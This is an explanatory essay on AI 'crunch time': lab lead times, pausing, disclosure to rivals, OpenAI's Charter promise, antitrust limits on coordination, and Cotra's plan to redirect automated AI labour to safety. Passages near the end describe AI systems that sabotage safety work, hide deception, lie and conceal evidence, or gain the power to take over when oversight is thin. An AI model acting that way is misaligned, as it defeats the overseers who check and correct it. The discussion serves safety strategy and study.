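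Some definitions of the period already assume part of this claim. *What distinguishes “early”, “mid” and “end” games?* includes a 2023 definition from Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He defined the endgame as the phase in which AI companies think of themselves as actively building models that will imminently be transformative and that pose a risk of taking over. He expected it to last about three years. Companies in that phase are aware of the risk by definition, but it remains uncertain whether such a phase will occur before someone builds a dangerous model.

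Stein-Perlman also writes that a pause that was not worthwhile earlier may become so in the endgame, either in a lab's own imperfect judgment or in the judgment of someone fully informed and wise. In the first case, a lab may refuse to pause in 2023 because it underestimates the danger, and learning more would correct the mistake. In the second, even a perfectly informed lab might refuse in 2023 and agree later, because a pause achieves more when a dangerous model is close. That lab would change its mind because the facts had changed, so the case for pausing later would hold even if strategic clarity never improved.

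### What showing one's hand would require

Stein-Perlman's proposal that a lab reveal its capabilities to rivals takes up only a few sentences, given as an example in a follow-up comment. To work, it would need at least proof of those capabilities, a clear request, a reason for rivals to reciprocate, and enough time for everyone to act on the answer.

A lab can prove a capability without publishing the model. It could invite rivals to send hard problems to an outside assessor, who would run the model on them and report the results. Someone else has to choose the problems, because the lab could pick ones its model happens to solve. Such a test sets a lower bound on what the model can do. It may not show whether the model is dangerous, in which case rivals learn only that they are behind.

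The request needs to be more specific than "partial transparency", which could mean anything from a safety report to access to unreleased models. Lab A might ask Lab B whether it has a comparable model, when it expects to have one, and what tests it will run before deploying it. Answering these questions would not commit Lab B to slowing down. Transparency helps Lab A mainly to decide how long it can wait, or as a first step towards asking for restraint.

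Lab B's reason to reciprocate is the weakest part, since it learns where Lab A stands whether or not it answers. It might answer because the demonstration frightened it, because a government expected it to, or because Lab A offered something in return, such as its safety methods. Lab B may also have an incentive to look further behind than it is, because if Lab A takes more time when its rivals are far behind, Lab B gains time to catch up. Weakness is also harder to prove than strength, because Lab A can let someone use its powerful model, while Lab B may be withholding a better model than the one it shows. An assessor would need to see Lab B's computing records or work inside the company to rule this out.

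A lab with a shorter lead needs its rival to hold back for longer and has less time to negotiate an agreement. If Lab A has a six-month lead and nine months of safety work to do, it needs Lab B to hold back for at least three months, and it has six months to get that promise and arrange for someone to check it. With the same work to do and a one-month lead, it would need a promise of at least eight months' restraint and would have one month to get it.

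Only the demonstration has to wait until crunch time. Labs could settle much of the rest years earlier, including who the assessor is, which tests count, what a rival has to reveal and whether competition law allows the labs to talk. If they leave this until one of them has a model to show, they will use up their lead time on procedure.

### The objection that clarity may never come

The two reasons for doubting that a clearer period will come involve different kinds of uncertainty. If new capabilities appear unpredictably as models grow, a lab will know how large its next training run is but not what the resulting model will be able to do. It could still know roughly who leads, since rivals' spending and computing power remain partly visible. If progress instead depends on new insights, even that estimate becomes unreliable, because a small team with the right idea could overtake a lab with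 ten times its budget, and rivals can't detect an idea.

Both reasons apply mainly to forecasts. After a lab has trained a model that surprises everyone, it can still test the model and demonstrate what it found. The proposal to reveal capabilities to rivals could therefore remain viable even if nobody predicted the model. But the lab would have no warning, so it would be drafting its request to rivals in the same weeks that it was working out what it had built.

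The discussion also included games that have no endgame, such as a single round of musical chairs or a tabletop game that follows an unpredictable story. Stein-Perlman added that games that can have an endgame often stop before reaching it, as many chess games do. For AI, the equivalent would be a catastrophe, or one lab's decisive success, while most labs still thought they were in the middle of the race.

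Another reader thought war and elections were better comparisons than chess. Unlike chess players, the sides in these contests hide things from each other until the end. Polls shortly before an election are usually better than polls a year earlier, but in a close race they mostly show that it is close, and by then the parties can change little. A contributor to *What distinguishes “early”, “mid” and “end” games?* described a similar pattern in any contest where several players expand into a limited space. At first the players hardly affect each other. In the middle, everything each one does matters to the others, and confusion is greatest. The end is easier to understand because the leader is wearing down the rest. If AI development follows this pattern, clarity arrives when one lab has pulled far ahead, and the labs that most need an agreement, those that are still level with each other,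 remain confused.

It may also be hard to tell when the end is near. Another contributor to the same discussion pointed out that exponential growth looks the same at every scale. If activity doubles every year, every year feels like the year of the big transition. In 2023 Stein-Perlman did not think crunch time had begun, and he expected to predict it reasonably well about a year ahead by noticing that AI systems were close to having dangerous capabilities. A critic replied that it had already begun, especially since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Someone else asked for criteria that the world had not yet met and that would identify crunch time before dangerous systems arrived, but nobody in the exchange had any. A comment on Tyre's post had raised the same problem two years earlier, asking who would declare crunch time and warning that people could waste much of it arguing about whether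 to do so.

Stein-Perlman fell back on arguing that people should plan for the possibility of greater clarity, including by working out what else might change. This is reasonable because many of the preparations take little effort. A standard test for dangerous capabilities, or a named person at each lab whom rivals can call, would be useful in a confused emergency as well as in a clear one. Staff at AI Impacts, a research group, discussed holding "fire drills", in which they would spend a day or a week pretending that DeepMind had just announced a major breakthrough, but they had not tried one by the time of the discussion under Tyre's post. However, the mere possibility of clarity does not justify large sacrifices. A lab that relaxed its precautions today because it expected to coordinate later would be relying on the strong claim that Stein-Perlman had given up.

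### Whether time near the end is worth more

Stein-Perlman argued for valuing time near the end in his series *Slowing AI* (2023). Researchers then have more powerful models and know better what critical models will look like, so they can choose better problems. Labs, governments and the public are also more aware of the danger and are trying to address it. Most importantly, a lab can spend the extra time and resources needed to align a critical model (the "alignment tax") only when it has the model. A month of delay years earlier may advance general research, but nobody can use it to test and retrain the model.

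He thought late time is roughly more valuable than early time, but that the size of the difference is unclear even for a particular goal. Many of the advantages depend on whether people realise they are near the end. The field will also be more crowded by then, so each person will have a smaller share of the influence, and the world may look much crazier and change much faster. He expected greater awareness of the risk to make slowing down easier, but commercial rewards to make it harder.

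Byrnes gives the strongest reasons to think that time near the end is a poor substitute for earlier time. Researchers near the end will be in a rush, because someone less careful will probably deploy if they do not, and hiring ten times as many people does not make most work go ten times as fast. Conceptual research may take years however many people work on it, and so may persuading a field of a counterintuitive idea. A team may have code that reliably reproduces a failure such as deception and still not know how to fix it, or may apply a patch that only makes the system better at hiding the problem. The right answer may even be to start again with a different kind of AI, and there would be no time for that. Byrnes also expects clarity to have a drawback that Stein-Perlman's short post leaves out, which is that delay becomes harder near the end, when powerful actors around the world can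 see that a sprint is feasible.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different tasks. A particular model can't be tested or retrained until it exists, but work on theory, training new researchers and building shared tools has to start early. Shlegeris made the same distinction when he planned for the endgame. He expected people mostly to apply alignment techniques that were already close to usable, and did not think they should count on having time to develop fundamentally new ones.

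One reader of Byrnes's post nevertheless saw a reason to want the endgame sooner. If AI systems do most of the research by then, and three companies have the best models, with one of the companies working mainly on safety, about a third of the automated research might go to safety. If five more companies that care little about safety catch up within two years, the share falls to about an eighth. This calculation assumes that AI systems can do useful alignment research and that nobody can influence the newcomers, but it illustrates why the number of labs near the frontier affects the value of time late in AI development.

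*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people shouldn't concentrate on scenarios in which the end comes soon just because time near the end is valuable. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research and development became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Effort could do more good if the date is early, because fewer people would be working on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher, leaving more risk to remove. But a later date would give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding, and AI progress after full automation would probably be slower, giving institutions more warning.

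Forethought makes the less familiar point that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well otherwise. Its two estimators broke down the chance of the future going well into the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people in charge with good values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise. One estimator put these at 76%, 97%, 57% and 50% for 2027, which multiply to 0.21, and at 80%, 96%, 65% and 55% for 2035, which multiply to 0.27. Averting a takeover is then worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario. The other estimator's figures give a ratio of about 1.5. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

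Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may well meet that bar, but that funders probably don't, because spending tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years is difficult. For efforts to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively favours the 2045 scenario. The two estimators disagreed widely about some inputs, with one giving a 57% chance and the other a 16% chance of good enough values in the 2027 scenario, and they say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

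Stein-Perlman compared early and late months on the way to the same event, while Forethought compares worlds in which the event happens at different dates, so Forethought's account does not refute Stein-Perlman's. But it weakens the idea that being close to the event is enough to understand it. In Forethought's account, people in 2035 understand their situation better than people in 2027 would because they have had eight more years of research and experience, although both groups are equally close to the event. If crunch time comes early, it may be both short and poorly understood.

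### Why a lab cannot burn the same lead twice

Time near the end also matters because a lab uses up its lead when it delays. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman observes that slowing down now mostly does not make it harder to slow down later. A law that slows dangerous AI today, for instance, makes similar laws more likely in future. The exception is a leading lab's lead, because whatever the lab uses up now is unavailable later.

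Suppose Lab A is again six months ahead of Lab B, and in two years it will build a critical model that needs four months of safety work. If it keeps its lead until then, it can do that work and still deploy two months before Lab B has an equivalent. If Lab A instead slows down for four months today while Lab B carries on, it will reach the critical model only two months ahead, and Lab B will have an equivalent two months before Lab A has finished making its own safe. Lab A uses four months of its lead in both cases, but it uses them to work on the dangerous model only in the first case.

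A slowdown imposed by law can have the same effect. Stein-Perlman's example is a temporary ban on training runs larger than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). If Lab A has just reached this limit and Lab B will reach it in six months, a six-month ban stops Lab A from making its models larger but never affects Lab B, which catches up on the day the ban ends. A longer ban would let labs further back catch up too. By contrast, Stein-Perlman expected a rise in the cost of computing power to slow all labs about equally, and a slower spread of ideas to slow the followers most.

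The table shows these cases for the same two labs, assuming that a lab's lead consists only of the size of the models it has trained and that the safety work always takes four months.

| What happens before the critical model | Lab A's lead when it builds the model | Position when Lab A finishes its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 6 months | 2 months ahead |
| Lab A alone slows down for 4 months | 2 months | 2 months behind |
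| A 6-month ban stops Lab A at its current size | None | 4 months behind |
| Higher costs make all progress take 50% longer | 9 months | 5 months ahead |

The third row is too pessimistic as a forecast, because Lab A could keep improving its algorithms and data during a ban and would probably keep part of its lead. Stein-Perlman himself said it is not obvious how much a mandatory pause on large training runs would slow dangerous progress or shrink the leaders' lead. The last row holds only while the higher costs last.

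A temporary limit may also shorten crunch time, though transformative AI would still come later than without the limit. Stein-Perlman imagined a lab that would normally increase its training compute tenfold every year but is limited to doubling it. After two years, the lab uses 4 times as much compute as at the start, instead of 100 times. If the limit then ends and the lab has the money and hardware, it can increase its compute by much more than tenfold in a year until it has largely caught up.

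On this basis, Stein-Perlman judged later in 2023 that it would be great if all the leading labs slowed down together during crunch time, but bad if they did so immediately, because labs outside the agreement would catch up. The argument assumes that a lab can save its lead for later. If discoveries leak and a lab's six-month lead shrinks by two months a year whatever it does, the lead will be gone in three years, and the lab would have done better to use it for safety work earlier. A lab that wants to save its lead may therefore have to publish less, and a demonstration to rivals has to show what a model can do without revealing how the lab built it.

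A lab that never intends to slow down can also race today and say it is saving its lead for the moment when delay will matter most. Rivals and governments could distinguish it from a sincere lab only if it had committed in advance to a recognisable moment and to what it would do then.

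## 2018 to 2025: a promise to stop competing, and the dispute over secrecy

OpenAI committed to something like this in its Charter, a statement of principles that dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

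In terms of the race models, OpenAI was declaring very low enmity towards careful rivals. A careful lab that believed the promise could spend four months on safety work without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. The promise also gives a rival a reason to respond well to a demonstration, which Stein-Perlman's proposal does not. A lab that proved it was close to AGI could ask OpenAI to keep its promise.

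However, OpenAI could keep the promise only if it knew how close the other project was to AGI, whether it was ahead of OpenAI, and how seriously it took safety. The suggested trigger is also a forecast. A project with a 29% chance of success each year has about an even chance over two years. OpenAI would therefore need to distinguish a rival with a 25% annual chance (44% over two years) from one with a 35% annual chance (58%), and nobody can forecast AGI that precisely.

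The promise also suits a race with one clear leader. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, though it excludes robots. By the end of 2025, anyone who shared his forecast would have thought that somebody had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whom to assist. If three labs are within weeks of each other, each can honestly say that no rival is clearly ahead.

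Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that OpenAI never defined what counts as a value-aligned project or as being close to AGI. Because OpenAI has not set these criteria, he thinks it is premature to worry about the company changing them.

### What became of the promise

The promise seems to have survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. The *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, which compares the safeguards before and after the restructuring, lists the promise as retained along with the rest of the Charter.

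In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which omits the promise to stop competing. Altman (2026) expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems. OpenAI could collaborate for a few months and then go back to competing, but it would not first have to decide who was ahead.

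Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But in his post, Altman neither repeats nor withdraws the old promise, although he says OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Willison noted that another commitment that depended on recognising AGI appeared to end the day after Altman's post. Under that commitment, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

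OpenAI's leaders have also come to describe competition as a safeguard. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that it helps prevent a concentration of power. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want many companies to succeed and reject a race with a sole winner. If OpenAI stopped competing to help the leader, there would be one fewer independent lab. Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on the 2018 promise when planning for crunch time.

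### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

A promise that depends on a rival's progress is of little use if the rival hides that progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects leading labs to hide theirs by default. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep the system secret for longer while using it to automate their own research, because they will fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder and a government that might shut them down.

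Kokotajlo's main concern is that too few people would be in a position to catch mistakes. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before concluding it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system that its overseers wrongly believe to be aligned. If the system is in fact aligned, its overseers will have unprecedented power, and even well-meaning people may be tempted to misuse it, for instance to avoid going on trial for earlier reckless decisions.

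Kokotajlo used to think openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because it would lead to an intense race that someone would win by cutting corners. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from Congress.

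Kokotajlo proposes that a company whose models reach a certain score on chosen benchmarks should publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it is using internally. He does not want companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The company would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its models are not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the models and the arguments. He says he is not confident in all this, and is less confident in the particular policies than in the diagnosis.

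Stein-Perlman wanted a lab to show its model to rivals so that they would hold back. Kokotajlo mainly wants scientists and the public to know about the model, and rivals would find out as a side effect. His plan can therefore do some good even if no rival responds well. It would also require a lab in a close race to disclose once it had reached the agreed score, whereas voluntary disclosure would let the lab keep quiet.

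### Whether disclosure would tighten the race

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so these companies might learn a lot from disclosure even if the Chinese government learned little. Published results and access to models could point competitors towards the right research, help them raise money and let them train their own models on a better model's answers. The commenter thought the disagreement might be about how much disclosure would speed competitors up.

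Another commenter replied that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose unilaterally, but that a rule for all companies should be judged by its overall effect. For this commenter, the main question was whether American companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind. If they do, disclosure that narrows the gaps will reduce safety spending, and people have to weigh that loss against the value of alerting everyone outside the industry. The commenter suspected that insiders and investors already know roughly what is happening, while the wider public can dismiss it as hype.

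Nobody in the thread offered evidence about safety spending. Kokotajlo claims in the post that rivals already race as hard as they can. If that were literally true, they could not become any less cautious. Brundage's chapter suggests that it was not quite true in 2025. Companies' reports on new models described external testing that lasted between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better safety processes and partly to competition. Competition had therefore intensified without the kind of disclosure Kokotajlo wants, but a lab that tests for three weeks can still cut that to three days. Brundage also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do, so what labs learn about each other can affect how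 careful they are.

A later commenter thought that transparency would probably increase safety spending, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it. Ideally, information would flow only from the most reckless companies to the more careful ones. A transparency rule for all companies might send it the other way, because companies that spend more on secrecy may also spend more on safety, and they would have the most to reveal.

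Another reader questioned how much there was to hide. If told that a lab was three to nine months ahead, he would guess that it was ahead on well-known problems such as longer tasks, memory and hallucinations. One critic shared Kokotajlo's worry about concentrated power but not his hope that openness would help. The critic thought that whoever chooses the system's goals holds the power, and that informing the President would only transfer that power from the company to the White House.

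### The cost of pooled insights

Openness between labs can also speed up the whole field. Suppose Lab A and Lab B are level, and each has discovered a training method worth six months of progress that the other lacks. If they exchange methods, both move forward by six months. Neither gains a lead, but people preparing for a critical model have six months less to do so. That is a quarter of their remaining time if the model was two years away, and three quarters if it was eight months away. Companies may invest less in new methods if they expect to have to share them, which would partly offset the speedup. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post raised this possibility but did not trust it much.

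Whether pooling is harmful depends on what the labs do with the time they save. If they have agreed to finish their safety work before deploying, and no other lab is close, they can spend the six months testing the actual model. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful leader could work this way, because the leader would gain OpenAI's help and lose a competitor. But if Lab C is one month behind, the combined project may just reach the dangerous point sooner.

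Labs can reduce this drawback by sharing safety work and keeping other research to themselves. OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to publish less of its AI research over time, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Felstead's suggestions for collaboration include testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful in crunch time, but a competitor would also learn more from them about what was coming.

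### When coordination breaks competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. A promise between labs to delay their models can look like a restriction on output. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit for competition.

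Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model. Other labs pause similar work when they hear of the result, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what makes the labs pause.

| Version of the scheme | What makes labs pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
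|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because the labs have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | Considerable, and courts may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | Some, although independent and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

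Under its Charter promise, OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, but it could assist another lab only with that lab's consent. Once the two labs agreed on terms, they might have made an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks the promise could raise antitrust issues, depending on the details.

The same distinction applies to Stein-Perlman's proposal. Showing rivals what a model can do is probably the safest part, because a lab can decide to do it on its own. Asking for information in return is riskier. A lab deciding how long it can safely wait would want to know something very close to its rivals' projected release dates, which Felstead gives as an example of commercially sensitive information that could help competitors coordinate without a formal agreement.

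Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most safety collaboration, but that uncertainty and the cost of an investigation may put labs off. He suggests several safe harbours, meaning rules that protect specified conduct from prosecution or at least guarantee it a more lenient test:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees joint research the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act excludes restrictions on output, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, last a limited time and are open to review.
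- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do this.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. The old ones protected some groups of companies with no more than 20% of a market, which would be little help to the leading labs, so Felstead wants a specific safe harbour for AI safety research.
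- Labs can already ask the Department of Justice whether it would sue over a planned collaboration. It may decline to answer, and a favourable answer does not prevent it from suing later.

Guidance is quicker to produce than legislation but protects labs less, because state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private parties bring most US antitrust cases.

The question became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several labs called for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported concerns that it would strengthen the largest companies. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Free Press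 Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence in its safety work.

Antitrust officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety collaboration was already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern.

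These assurances help labs that want to warn each other about a vulnerability more than labs that want to slow down together. The official policy on sharing cybersecurity information, which Woodward alluded to, does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the existing safe harbours in *AI Pacing Agreements* as only partial protection for labs that agree to slow down. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust*, whether such agreements were ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

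### Whether reaching AGI sooner would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Brundage, argues that moving faster toward AGI could make the world more stable. In her view, the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, and moving faster would shorten that period.

Kreps draws on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that the problem gets worse when states cannot distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, because much of its progress is in data, code and private computing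 clusters. She also expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published tests, the scale of computing and similar signs. She acknowledges that a state may be at a disadvantage if it is open about its progress when others are not, and suggests proceeding in small, verifiable steps.

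Speed helps only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a misjudgement leads to disaster. Over ten years the total risk is about 26%, and over three years it is about 9%. But if racing to finish in three years raises the annual risk to 9%, the total is about 25%, and almost all the benefit disappears.

Brundage gives reasons to expect such an increase. Companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and automated weapons could escalate a conflict before people could intervene. A government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might also attack first. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after both sides had spent a long time developing ideas about deterrence and investing in diplomacy, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Brundage also expects most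 of the relevant capabilities by the end of 2027, which would leave few years of ambiguity to avoid.

The volume's editors think the dispute probably depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes transparency less likely. This is a serious difficulty for Kreps, because her argument relies on rivals being able to see each other's progress, and a race gives them reasons to hide it. Brundage also wants visibility, but through common safety standards, audits and tracking of computing hardware.

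Two other contributors consider how much being first would matter. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival would still have many ways to retaliate. Leaders who accepted this would have less reason to panic over a small gap. But Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack a rival simply because it wrongly believes the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A lab that demonstrates a powerful model could therefore alarm a foreign government even if the model offers no such advantage.

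## Late 2025 to early 2026: crunch time as the automation of AI research

In 2023 nobody in the forum discussion had criteria for recognising crunch time before dangerous systems arrived. Ajeya Cotra has since tied it to an event that a lab could observe. She advised the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, she says crunch time begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI and lasts until AI becomes too powerful to control. During that period, she says, people can still use AI for safety and defence.

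### What opens the window and how long it lasts

Crunch time begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading lab, and perhaps at its rivals. Progress that people had expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months, which would be 5 to 60 times faster. Cotra thinks the AI systems may not be very dangerous at first, but that labs could move quickly to systems far beyond human ability.

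Her usual figure for the length of the window is 12 months, although she also mentions two years and six. Her plan for using this time needs at least about six months, and people have to notice the window approaching. If AI went from general competence to superintelligence in days or weeks, they would have no time to respond. She would much prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years, and would rather labs moved forward slowly throughout than paused for a decade and then jumped ahead suddenly.

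### Redirecting AI labour

Cotra expects that, by default, almost all AI labour would go into making AI more capable. She wants labs to redirect as much of it as they can toward protecting people from the next generation of systems. The most basic task is aligning both the systems doing the work and those they help to build. AI could also find and repair weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them, speed up the detection of new pathogens and the development of treatments, and help rival countries find agreements they can accept.

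A complete pause would put 0% of AI labour into making AI more capable, and the default is close to 100%. Labs could choose any share in between and change it over time. Cotra thinks it may sometimes be worth making AI more capable before stopping, if the resulting systems would be, for example, much better at biodefence but still controllable. Systems that are good at AI research could also help to train other systems for tasks that AI does badly.

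OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include the use of AI for safety work in their published plans. But Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, points out that none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to it. Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies won't redirect much of that labour to safety. A lab with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able people might assign only 100 of them, or 0.1%, to safety, though that could still be more safety researchers than it had before.

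Cotra's account of the incentives suggests why labs avoid naming a figure. A lab that redirected labour on its own could lose its lead, so promising a large share would mean accepting that risk. It could instead use the labour to make products that customers want or, if it sought power for itself, to get further ahead. Governments could set a minimum share, but they would have to define safety research and employ auditors with the technical knowledge to check each team's work. Wiblin suggested that labs could sign a contract to devote half their computing power to safety, but Cotra expected this to run into the antitrust problems that Felstead describes. She hopes labs will raise the share gradually, because large companies find sudden changes of direction difficult.

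### Early warnings and what rivals would learn from them

Cotra wants the public to know when crunch time is starting. Benchmark scores are a poor warning sign, because models keep reaching the top of one set of tests before researchers write a harder one, and perfect scores on the 2025 tests would not have shown that a model could take over the world. The clearest sign would be a lab making discoveries faster than before, but this sign comes late. She would also like companies to run controlled trials that compare teams with and without the newest AI tools. METR had already run such a trial with software developers and found that the tools slowed them down, but she did not expect that result to last.

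Like Kokotajlo, Cotra wants labs to publish their best internal scores. She wants them to do this at fixed intervals, such as every three months, and not only when they release a model. The table lists this and other disclosures she asks for. She discusses what rivals would learn mainly in relation to the pace of research, so most of the table's last column is inference.

| What the lab would disclose | What the public would learn | What a rival could infer |
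|---|---|---|
| Best internal benchmark scores | Whether unreleased models are far ahead of public ones | Who leads and roughly by how much |
| Pace of new research insights, and results of internal trials | Whether AI is speeding up AI research | Whether the lead is likely to grow or shrink |
| Share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | How much authority staff have given to AI | Something about the lab's pace, although careless labs could also score highly |
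| Serious incidents, such as a model lying and hiding the evidence | Whether the lab can trust its models | Little about the lab's position, but possibly a warning about similar models |
| Division of staff and AI labour between safety and capabilities | Whether the lab is following its safety plan | How much the lab is holding back |

The first two disclosures together would help a rival estimate lead time. According to Cotra, companies don't regard benchmark scores as sensitive but do want to hide the pace of their insights. A fast pace would attract imitators, and a slow one would embarrass the company and discourage investors. Incident reports would also embarrass the company.

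The last disclosure in the table may help coordination most, because it is evidence of how careful a rival is likely to be, which is what matters in a stag hunt. But a lab could relabel ordinary research as safety work, and Cotra herself wants honest reports on this only if people can get them without creating bad incentives.

She suggests that labs could report to a third party that publishes only figures for the whole industry, but doubts that this would hide much with so few companies. If two labs report and the average is 50%, a lab that reported 40% knows that the other reported 60%. With three labs, each learns the average of the other two.

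Reporting only to a government would reveal less to rivals. Cotra thinks this would be better than nothing, but that a small, often understaffed agency could not interpret the evidence quickly enough or persuade others to act on it. She compares sounding the alarm to the early debate about COVID, which involved the whole of society. If sceptical experts looked at the data and publicly changed their minds, that would carry more weight than an official warning or rumours from San Francisco. Once everyone knew that perhaps 6 to 18 months remained, labs might be able to agree to redirect their AI labour together. Stein-Perlman similarly hopes that clarity will make coordination possible, but Cotra expects that people will need reporting rules to get that clarity.

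### Cotra's doubts about the plan

The AI systems might also have their own aims and sabotage the work. Cotra points out that this problem goes beyond alignment research, because a system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would also have a reason to do biodefence badly. Checking everything the AI does slows it down, but checking too little may give it the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems they do not fully trust.

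AI might also become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else. A lab would then know it had six months left but have no AI labour worth redirecting. AI tends to improve fastest at tasks where success is quick to judge, such as writing code that runs, so it may write a convincing plan for making protective equipment long before it can spend a year managing the factories. Much safety research is similar enough to ordinary AI research that AI may still help with it, but moral philosophy and policy design are not.

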